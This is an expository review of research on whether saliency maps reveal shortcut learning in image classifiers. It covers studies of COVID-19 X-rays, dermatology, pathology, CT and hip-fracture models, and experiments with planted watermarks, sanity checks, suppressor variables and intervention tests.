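In 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often taking all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to audit them. Nature Machine Intelligence later published the study, according to their computer science school at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021).

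DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The first dataset imitated commonly used ones. It combined 408 images from an online collection, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 older X-rays from NIH. The second was meant to be fairer, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain.

Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from it and 0.76 on the second. For networks trained on the second, AUC fell from 0.995 on new images from it to 0.70 on the first. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first drop removes about half of the networks' apparent advantage over chance. The researchers tested whether simpler models would do better on other data and whether the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently, but neither explained the gap. Physics World's *Machine-learning models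 that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, based on an interview with the two lead researchers, also reports that they found the drop before searching for particular shortcuts.

The team made the maps with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines instead of one. The baselines were training X-rays without COVID-19, so each map showed what set an image apart from a typical negative one. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should, but many highlighted features that radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19, such as left-right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

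The researchers then tried a technique that doesn't depend on attribution. They trained a pair of networks to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. Two more networks were trained to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones, which pushed the first pair to copy every visible difference. Redrawing an image twice also had to restore the original, so that the networks would alter the X-ray they were given instead of generating an unrelated one. The redrawn X-rays had clearer or cloudier lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also gained or lost markers and had different borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably changed their answers when given these images. This confirms that the changes include what the classifiers use, but it doesn't show whether they use the markers or the lungs, because both changed at once.

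Manual edits can separate them. The team swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the classifier's output in log odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in positive images.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 after the edit |
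|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | About 50% |
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | About 99% |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | Under 1% |

All three changes were much larger than those random patches usually produced. By the team's significance formula, at most four of the 1,000 random patches had a bigger effect in any test. But only the first edit brought the classifier close to changing its diagnosis. The markers and shoulders clearly influence the output, but these examples do not show that either one determines it.

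The shoulders are the best argument for the maps in this study, because their position was a much less obvious cue than the markers, which were already known by 2020, partly because of the pneumonia study. (DeGrave and colleagues cite that study as evidence that models can detect pneumonia from text on X-rays, which goes a step beyond what it tested.) The team noticed that maps highlighted the shoulders in positive images but not in negative ones, guessed that the network used their presence in the upper corners as a cue, and then tested the guess. The researchers could also find differences between the sources without a map. When they averaged all the X-rays from each source, the averages differed visibly in their markers and borders.

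DeGrave and colleagues also point out that external testing alone can miss shortcuts that work at other hospitals too. Networks trained to recognize a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back, did so very well in both datasets, with AUCs of at least 0.949. If sicker patients get one type of X-ray more often at every hospital, a classifier could use the X-ray type as a shortcut and still pass the external test. The researchers conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the drop in performance on external data and from the fact that some shortcuts transfer between hospitals, rather than measuring it directly.

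*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) examined three published COVID-19 X-ray networks on COVIDx, a widely used open dataset. All had AUCs above 0.93 there and did clearly worse on outside images. In a clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps, the highlighted areas were often bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy lungs typical of the disease. That is a good reason to distrust the networks, but it doesn't identify the cue they used. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx differed in sharpness and contrast, cues that would be hard to recognize in any map. The researchers found these differences with detector networks, each built to respond to one such property. If a sharpness detector can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, other networks could use sharpness as a shortcut.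 The researchers found no such differences in three datasets put together by medical professionals.

### Skin, tissue and CT images

In skin images, saliency maps did raise the suspicion of shortcut learning. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), Young, Booth and colleagues trained 30 networks to tell melanoma from harmless moles in close-up photographs. The networks had an average AUC of 0.85, better than the roughly 0.79 that the researchers quote for dermatologists. They then computed maps for a random selection of the networks, using Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP, which is related to LIME, hides patches of the image and uses a rule from game theory to divide the network's score fairly among them.

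Most of the maps were too ambiguous to interpret. A few highlighted the dark corners that the instrument's round lens leaves in some photographs. In one case, a network classified a melanoma as a harmless mole with a confidence of 0.996, and its map highlighted the corners. Another network with the same AUC classified the image correctly. Among three networks with identical AUCs, the maps differed by about 20% on a measure of image similarity, so equal accuracy did not show that the networks used the same features.

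Young and colleagues checked that the maps depended on the networks' weights, but they did not crop or lighten the corners to see whether the diagnosis changed. The influence of the dark corners therefore remains a well-founded suspicion. Their test set had 400 images, and they expect that looking through the maps for spurious cues will become impractical for large test sets. One response is to sort the maps into groups, as SpRAy does.

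Their own suggestion was to use maps at the moment of diagnosis instead. If a map clearly lies on something irrelevant, the doctor could ignore that prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a version of this idea on chest X-rays. They trained two networks at NIH and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For every map they calculated

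$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

so that a map spread evenly over the image has $E = 1$. If maps could flag errors, correct findings should have a higher $E$ than false alarms by the network. For one of the networks, with Grad-CAM, $E$ separated the two no better than chance at NIH (AUC 0.484) and only moderately in Hanoi (0.618). The network's own confidence did better at both, with 0.646 and 0.685. Adding $E$ to an error detector based on confidence did not help at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made this network's detector worse. At NIH a more concentrated map had gone with slightly more errors, and in Hanoi the relation ran the other way.

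This is strong evidence against using maps as an automatic alarm for single X-rays, but weaker evidence about finding shortcuts, because a program computed $E$ and nobody looked at the maps for a repeated pattern. A shortcut inside the chest region, such as a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, would also count as a plausible explanation.

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* reports encouraging results for saliency maps on tissue slides, but the researchers largely knew what they were looking for. They trained networks to recognize tumors in small patches of stained tissue and used LRP to study three kinds of bias. The first affected the labels of the whole dataset. The second was an artificial flaw they added to the images of one class. The third came from leaving dead tissue out of the training images,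 after which they examined how the network handled it. They report that the first two kinds were detectable from a single image and the third from a few, and that even very small flaws showed up. Reducing the labeling bias raised the AUC by about 5%. These results show that LRP can display a bias to a viewer who knows it is there, but not whether a pathologist without that knowledge would have spotted it.

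The CT case also began with a suspicion. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2021) used 746 scans that other researchers had collected from papers about COVID-19. Some of the positive scans had letters or colored marks on them, which anyone could see by opening the files. The team compared seven saliency methods across several networks. They judged VGG16 the most affected by such artifacts and DenseNet the least, although all the networks scored between 80% and 90% on the usual measures. The maps were useful here for comparing how much the artifacts affected networks with similar accuracy, which the team could not have learned from looking at the scans.

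The source of the scans could also suggest a shortcut. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) argues that hidden differences between positive and negative scans are very likely whenever the two come from separate sources, especially if a network's accuracy seems unrealistically high. It cites a network whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset.

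### Scanner and patient variables in hip X-rays

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, traced a model's shortcuts without a saliency map. They had seen networks in the pneumonia study exploit information about which hospital an X-ray came from, so they asked what else networks could detect from an X-ray. They had 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, with records of each patient and of how the hospital handled the scan.

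The first test was whether a model could predict these 19 variables from the image. It predicted all of them better than chance, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00), the manufacturer (0.98) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). It predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Most of the 19 variables were also associated with fracture, so the model could have used them as shortcuts to predict fractures.

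To find out whether it did, the researchers changed which X-rays were in the test set without altering the images themselves. They kept all 207 test X-rays labeled as showing fractures and paired each with an X-ray without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible on chosen variables. If most X-rays with fractures come from one scanner, for example, then in a test set matched on scanner, most X-rays without fractures do too, so recognizing the scanner no longer helps the model detect fractures.

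With randomly chosen partners, the AUC was 0.77. Matching by age and sex hardly changed it (0.76). Matching by all the patient variables, which also included weight relative to height, pain and a recent fall, lowered it to 0.67. When the researchers also matched the hospital variables, such as scanner and department, it fell to 0.52, no better than guessing. The model had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures beyond what could be predicted from these variables.

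The fracture model was simple, which limits how far this result extends. The researchers took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers, and fitted a basic statistical model to them. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the model's heavy reliance on it is not surprising. Another team's stronger hip-fracture model, which first zoomed in on the joint and used much more detailed images, kept its AUC of 0.99 after matching, although that team had fewer recorded variables to match on.

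Matching works even for cues spread across the whole image, such as the brightness or texture that a scanner gives an X-ray. But it requires someone to have recorded the variable, and the largest public collections of medical images lack details about the scanner. It also shows only that a group of variables matters, not which pixels reveal them.

| Case | First warning sign | Role of the map | Confirming test |
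|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | Lower AUC at other hospitals | Illustrated how a separate network recognized the hospital | Training sets with different pneumonia rates at each hospital; no test of the token |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Lower AUC on another dataset | Suggested particular cues, including the shoulders | Swapped markers and moved shoulders |
| Skin photographs | Maps that highlighted dark corners | Raised the suspicion | None |
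| Tissue slides | Biases the researchers set out to study | Made those biases visible | Higher AUC after they reduced the labeling bias |
| COVID-19 CT scans | Letters and colored marks on the scans | Compared how strongly networks relied on them | Comparison of seven map methods |
| Hip X-rays | The earlier pneumonia study | None | Test sets matched by patient and hospital variables |

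## Does a highlighted cue prove that the model relies on it?

A map that highlights a watermark is good evidence of a shortcut only if maps rarely highlight watermarks the model doesn't rely on. Famous discoveries can't show how often maps give such false alarms, because they are mostly cases where the model did rely on the highlighted cue. Measuring the rate requires training some networks that rely on a cue and others that don't, then computing maps for both on the same pictures. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience*, using watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs.

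### One watermark, three kinds of training data

The researchers took 4,800 photographs each of dogs and cats and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, a pale, translucent logo near the top, so the watermark predicted the label. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it did not predict the label. In the third, no photographs had it. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on new photographs with all three arrangements of the watermark. The table gives the AUC.

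| Training pictures | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each class | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows networks using the watermark as a shortcut. They did best when the watermark was associated with dogs and lost 13 points when that association was gone. They did worst when the watermark was split evenly between cats and dogs, because they then tend to rank a cat with the watermark as more likely to be a dog than a dog without it. Removing the watermark from every picture disturbs the ranking less because it shifts all the pictures' scores in the same direction.

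The researchers then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. Three are Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, called ε and αβ. (The αβ version had the same settings as in the study that found the horse tag.) Deconvolution is an early relative of the input gradient, and Gradient SHAP is a relative of Integrated Gradients. For each map they calculated

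$$R = \frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the watermark}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole picture}}$$

The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so $R = 2$ means it receives about 24% of the total importance. On pictures without the watermark, the same area had an average $R$ between 1.0 and 1.2. The next table gives the averages for pictures with the watermark. Its last two columns give the percentage of the variation in $R$ that two factors explain: whether the test picture has the watermark, and whether the watermark was informative or uninformative in training.

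| Method | $R$, trained with watermark mostly on dogs | $R$, trained with it on half of each class | $R$, trained without it | Explained by presence in the picture | Explained by informativeness in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
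| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |

The watermark received roughly twice the average importance whether or not the network had learned to use it as a shortcut. It received the most importance in networks that had never encountered it in training. The choice among the three kinds of training data explained 8% to 31% of the variation, mainly because of the high values in these networks. An engineer who took a high $R$ as a sign of a shortcut would therefore have suspected the wrong networks. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

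The difference between informative and uninformative watermarks is small but real, and with 1,440 test pictures, Clark and colleagues could detect it easily for every method. But an engineer with only one network and its saliency maps has no second network for comparison, and couldn't tell whether an $R$ of 1.8 should have been 1.7.

### Edges and bright pixels

If training explains so little, something in the pictures themselves must explain the importance scores. Clark and colleagues applied an edge filter, which uses no network, to the same photographs. It compares each pixel with its four neighbors and gives a large value wherever brightness changes abruptly. Its average $R$ on watermarked pictures was 1.7, the same as for most attribution methods applied to networks for which the watermark was uninformative. Treating each pixel's brightness as its importance gave 1.4.

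A watermark adds both edges and brightness. To separate their effects, the researchers reversed the brightness encoding, so that 1 meant the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The images look the same to a person, and networks trained with the new encoding were just as accurate. The edge filter's results also stay the same, because it uses only the size of brightness differences. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without the watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the two kinds of networks trained with watermarks. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned extra importance to the watermark.

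A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose a score is $2v$, where $v$ is the pixel's brightness. In the reversed code, the pixel's value is $u = 1 - v$, and the same score becomes $2 - 2u$. For a bright pixel with $v = 0.9$, the score is 1.8 in both codes, but gradient times input is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 in the usual code and −2 × 0.1 = −0.2 in the reversed one. The importance assigned to the pixel is a ninth as large in magnitude because the pixel's value is now close to zero. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline has the same problem. That baseline is a black picture in the usual code and a white one in the reversed code, so a white watermark gets little importance in the reversed code because it hardly differs from the baseline.

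A second experiment tested lightness, a cue with no specific location in the image. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. In one version of the data, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter, and in a third they gave all pictures the same distribution of lightness. Networks trained on the first version had an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class, so lightness was a much stronger shortcut than the watermark. Yet four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whatever the training data. If the maps had reflected the shortcut, lightness should have gained importance in both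 brightened and darkened pictures, and only in networks that had learned to use it. Only deconvolution showed this pattern.

### The sanity checks of 2018

Researchers had suspected for years that some saliency maps reflect the input image more than the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and compares the new maps with the original. The network can no longer classify anything, so a map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. The second compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one that has memorized randomly shuffled labels.

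The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each layer and produces crisp, attractive maps, but these hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, also failed. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had become random, but positive and negative values were scrambled. The maps therefore still correlated with the originals when the signs were removed, but the correlation fell to about zero almost at once when they were kept.

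The argument over signs had begun a few months earlier with the group's workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied with a defense of Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They attributed the apparent lack of sensitivity to two choices: taking absolute values, and counting pixels that match the black baseline. About 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit is black, and Integrated Gradients gives those pixels exactly zero for any network, so two maps of the same digit automatically agree on most pixels. When they counted only the other pixels, the correlation between absolute values fell to about 0.4, which is also what two random maps produce when both are multiplied by the same digit. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero. They conceded that people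 look at pictures rather than correlations, and that careless coloring can lose the information in the numbers.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in sanity checks. If a picture contains a single centered digit, the map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but the map for a random network may do so too, so similar maps reveal little about the method. They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. On the same picture, maps for the first network highlighted the digit, while maps for the second highlighted the added shape. This was true even with Guided Backpropagation. The researchers judged example maps by eye, but the difference is hard to explain if a map shows only the edges in a picture.

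Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had developed LRP, found faults in the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that a method can score very well by producing random noise, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also showed that when only the upper layers are randomized, the lower layers can still ignore the same parts of a picture as before, such as a smooth lake, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly when the researchers randomized weights, but clearly beat the gradient when they covered the highlighted parts of the picture and measured how the prediction changed.

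*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported more favorable results, finding that all methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to random weights. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes for the test. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps. The other replaces the comparison with a measure of how much more disordered a map becomes once the whole network is random. No saliency method performed best across their networks and datasets.

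The dispute weakens the case against particular methods, but even a perfect version of the test would show only that a map depends on the weights. The maps in the 2026 experiment did depend on the weights, since $R$ differed between the three kinds of networks. But they failed at the harder task of distinguishing a network that relied on the watermark from one that did not.

### How far the 2026 result reaches

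Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers can no longer validly assume that attributions primarily reflect a model's behavior. Their data support this for the methods and networks they tested, but some features of the experiment limit how far the conclusion generalizes.

One limitation is that the watermark added little to what the networks could learn from the animals. Ranking every picture with the watermark above every picture without it would give an AUC of 0.80, while networks trained without watermarks reached 0.90 from the animals alone. Adding the watermark raised this only to 0.92, so the networks still needed the animals to reach that score. If a network had relied almost entirely on a watermark, the maps might well have assigned it far more importance. The maps for Yona and Greenfeld's networks, whose whole task depended on one object, did highlight that object. The lightness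 experiment also involved a strong shortcut, but lightness covers the whole picture, so the result is weak evidence about a small cue such as a tag in a corner.

The researchers also reduced every map to absolute values. In a network that has learned the shortcut, the watermark should count as evidence for "dog", while in another network it might count slightly for one class in some pictures and against it in others. Absolute values make these cases look alike, and in the 2018 dispute the signs held most of the information about the network. Keeping the signs, as LRP's red and blue maps do, might therefore have made the networks easier to tell apart, though a person would still need to know how much red is normal.

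Grad-CAM was not among the five methods. It doesn't multiply by pixel brightness, so the reversal seen with the inverted code doesn't directly apply to it, and it passed the 2018 tests. It is still unknown whether Grad-CAM would put less importance on an irrelevant watermark. Clark and colleagues also tested only one standard type of network and left the methods at their default settings, arguing that in practice nobody has the correct answers needed to tune them.

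The highest values are also the hardest to interpret. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark, so the unfamiliar mark disturbed their predictions. A map that highlights the watermark is therefore partly right, even though these networks never learned a shortcut. The networks trained on evenly split data give a clearer example of a false alarm. Their AUC was 0.89 however the watermark was distributed, yet the mark still received up to 1.7 times the average importance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also measured false alarms in their 2022 study, using other cues and methods.

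The discovery of the horse tag still holds, because researchers confirmed it by editing photographs. But the result makes a first look at a map weaker evidence that the model relies on a highlighted cue. It probably also affects methods such as SpRAy, since maps with a bright watermark could form a distinct group whether or not the network uses the watermark.

### Features that help without predicting the label

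Even a map that describes a network's calculation exactly can mislead someone who is looking for shortcuts. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain why with a model that has two features. The label $z$ is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. The best linear model subtracts one from the other:

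$$S = x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z$$

With some made-up values for the noise, this gives:

| Label $z$ | Noise $\eta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The second feature alone is useless for guessing the label, since it is 3 for both labels in the first two rows and −2 for both in the last two. The sign of the first feature alone sometimes gives the wrong label, as in the second row, where the feature is positive but the label is −1. Together, the two features always give the correct label. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

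The weights are 1 and −1, so the gradient makes the two features equally important. On the first row, gradient times input gives 4 and −3. In a more general version, where the noise in the two features is only partly shared, the weight on the suppressor relative to the other weight is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c \, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two noises and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and twice as much noise in the first feature, the ratio is −1.6, and the feature that carries no information about the label gets the larger weight.

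Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressors. They suggest that suppressors in photographs could include lighting, weather or an object that partly hides the animal. A watermark across a dog's ear could also be one, because a network that recognizes the mark can discount its effect on the pixels underneath. Someone who saw the watermark highlighted might try to fix a network that was handling it properly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many methods give importance to suppressors, but calls the extent of the problem in practice hard to estimate. Suppression can't have been the main cause in the watermark experiment, because $R$ was highest in networks that had never had a watermark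 to discount.

Information about the data can resolve the ambiguity. A method called Pattern measures how each feature varies with the model's score over many examples. In the example above, $x_2$ doesn't vary with the score, so Pattern assigns it zero importance. A saliency map for a single image doesn't contain this information.

### What an intervention test measures

To say that a model relies on a watermark is to say that its output would be different if the watermark were absent and the rest of the picture stayed the same. An intervention test measures that difference directly:

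$$\Delta_c = S_c(\text{picture with the cue}) - S_c(\text{same picture without the cue})$$

If adding the watermark to many photographs of both animals raises the score for "dog", and adding a control patch of the same size does not, then the network uses the watermark as evidence for "dog". A bright area on a saliency map could reflect this reliance, but it could also come from the pixel's brightness, the baseline, an unfamiliar shape or a suppressor.

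Clark and colleagues' results show the difference between a cue being highlighted and a model relying on it. Their test sets contained the same photographs and differed only in which ones had the watermark, so comparing the AUCs is an intervention test. Moving the watermark from mostly dogs to half of each class lowered the AUC by 13 points in networks that had learned the shortcut and by almost nothing in networks trained with an uninformative watermark. Yet Integrated Gradients gave the two groups similar average values, 1.8 and 1.7.

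The result of the test can depend on how it changes the cue. In the first row of the suppressor example's table, the features are 4 and 3 and the score is 1. Overwriting the second feature with 0 raises the score to 4, which makes it seem that the model relies on that feature. But if the noise had been 0, the features would have been 1 and 0, and the score would still be 1. Haufe and colleagues make this point with a nearly identical example. Wilming and colleagues show that common tests of a map's accuracy favor methods that highlight suppressors, because these tests delete or shuffle one feature at a time. For a watermark, it is therefore safer to paste a realistic one onto a clean photograph, or to use the original photograph from before someone added it, than to cover the area with a gray box.

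Often no copy of the picture without the cue exists, so the tester has to hide the cue. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates this for cues that a person can name, such as "smiling". The program finds 50 pictures that match the description, hides the patches where the cue appears and records how much the probability of a class falls. It tries seven ways of hiding the patches, including blurring them and filling them with black, and keeps the one that best removes the cue from a separate model's description of the picture. But a filled patch is an unfamiliar object with sharp edges, and the watermark experiment showed that an unfamiliar mark can lower a network's accuracy.

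An intervention test requires a suspected cue, and it can miss a cue the model relies on if other parts of the image provide the same information. In the pneumonia study, erasing the metal token might not have changed the predictions even of a network that used it, because the rest of the X-ray still revealed the hospital.

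## When does a saliency map miss a shortcut?

A saliency map misses a shortcut when it shows no sign of a cue that the model relies on. As with false alarms, researchers measure this with planted cues, because shortcuts that the maps fail to reveal don't become well-known examples. Adebayo and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper on unknown cues and also ran a separate study with 200 people.

### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

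They used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognizing ten breeds of dog. For each task, they altered the training images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the images of children before puberty. In other versions of the data, they gave the same class a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

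A planted cue doesn't become a shortcut unless the network learns to use it, so the researchers gave every network a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the network did not assign to the altered class $j$, added the cue, and counted how many now went to that class:

$$\text{score} = P\big(\text{prediction with cue} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without cue} \neq j\big)$$

If the tag moves 90 of 100 such X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. This intervention test doesn't depend on any saliency map. The researchers called a network a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85, and a normal model if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The results exclude networks in between, which rely moderately on a cue.

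Next they computed maps with the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They compared pairs of maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | First map | Second map | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | Shortcut model, image with the cue | Ideal map that colors only the cue | The map reveals the shortcut |
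| Cause for concern | Shortcut model, clean image | Normal model, clean image | Clean images give no warning |
| False alarm | Shortcut model, image with the cue | Normal model, image with the cue | A normal model looks defective |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal model, image with the cue | Ideal map that colors only the cue | A normal model looks defective |

The next table gives the results for the tag. Each cell lists hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs, in that order.

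| Method | Known-cue detection | False alarm against the ideal map | False alarm | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 |
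| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal a tag to someone who already suspects it, and report similar findings for the stripes. Guided Backpropagation did best at this but also produced the most false alarms.

The first two columns of figures are more worrying when compared, because they show that a map's resemblance to the tag is weak evidence of which model relies on it. With the plain gradient on dogs, the normal model's maps resembled the ideal map of the tag more closely (0.76) than the shortcut model's maps did (0.71). With SmoothGrad on knees, the two figures were almost equal. Clark and colleagues' later findings on watermarks agree with this. Part of the resemblance may come from the measure. A tag takes up a small part of the image, so two maps that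 are dark nearly everywhere else will score fairly high whatever they show at the tag.

For the blurred background, known-cue detection was only 0.13 to 0.35. Guided Backpropagation on hand X-rays scored 0.81 for the tag but 0.13 for the blur. By this measure, even an engineer who suspected the blur and examined blurred images could not have confirmed it from the maps. However, the ideal map for a blur covers the whole background, and a speckled gradient map would match it poorly even if most of the importance lay there. An appendix table gives much higher values for blurred hand X-rays, 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison under another name. The paper does not explain the difference.

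### Would two normal models differ as much?

The cause-for-concern measure simulates the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps would not alert her. Their own rule for reading SSIM doesn't support this very well: 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. In the tag experiment, the values for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients lie between 0.32 and 0.42, so the shortcut model's maps looked quite different from the normal model's, although none of the images had a tag. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, produced maps roughly similar enough to support the conclusion.

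Whether such a difference could serve as a warning depends on how much normal networks differ from each other. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind from different random starting points, but they don't report comparing the normal ones with each other.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, with 500,000 pictures in each half. They then compared the two networks' saliency maps on new pictures. They also measured the overlap between the 500 most important pixels in each map, dividing the number of shared pixels by the number in at least one set.

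| Method | SSIM between two ordinary networks | Overlap of the top 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.163 | 0.061 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.227 | 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.085 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.110 |

For the three methods that both teams tested, the maps from two ordinary networks were even less similar than the maps from Adebayo and colleagues' shortcut and normal models. Grad-CAM looks far more stable, but mainly because its maps consist of large smooth blobs. An overlap of 0.110 means only about 100 of the top 500 pixels coincided.

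Results on medical images are similar. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared glaucoma classifiers of the same design trained on different portions of the data. The median correlation between their maps was generally between 0 and 0.25 for two of the four designs, and higher for the other two. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) also tested how well maps agree between networks. According to Ye and Farnia, most methods failed this test.

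The unusual-looking maps in the 2022 experiment could thus reflect ordinary variation between networks. If so, the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues is right, but for a different reason. The maps do differ, but the difference doesn't indicate a defect.

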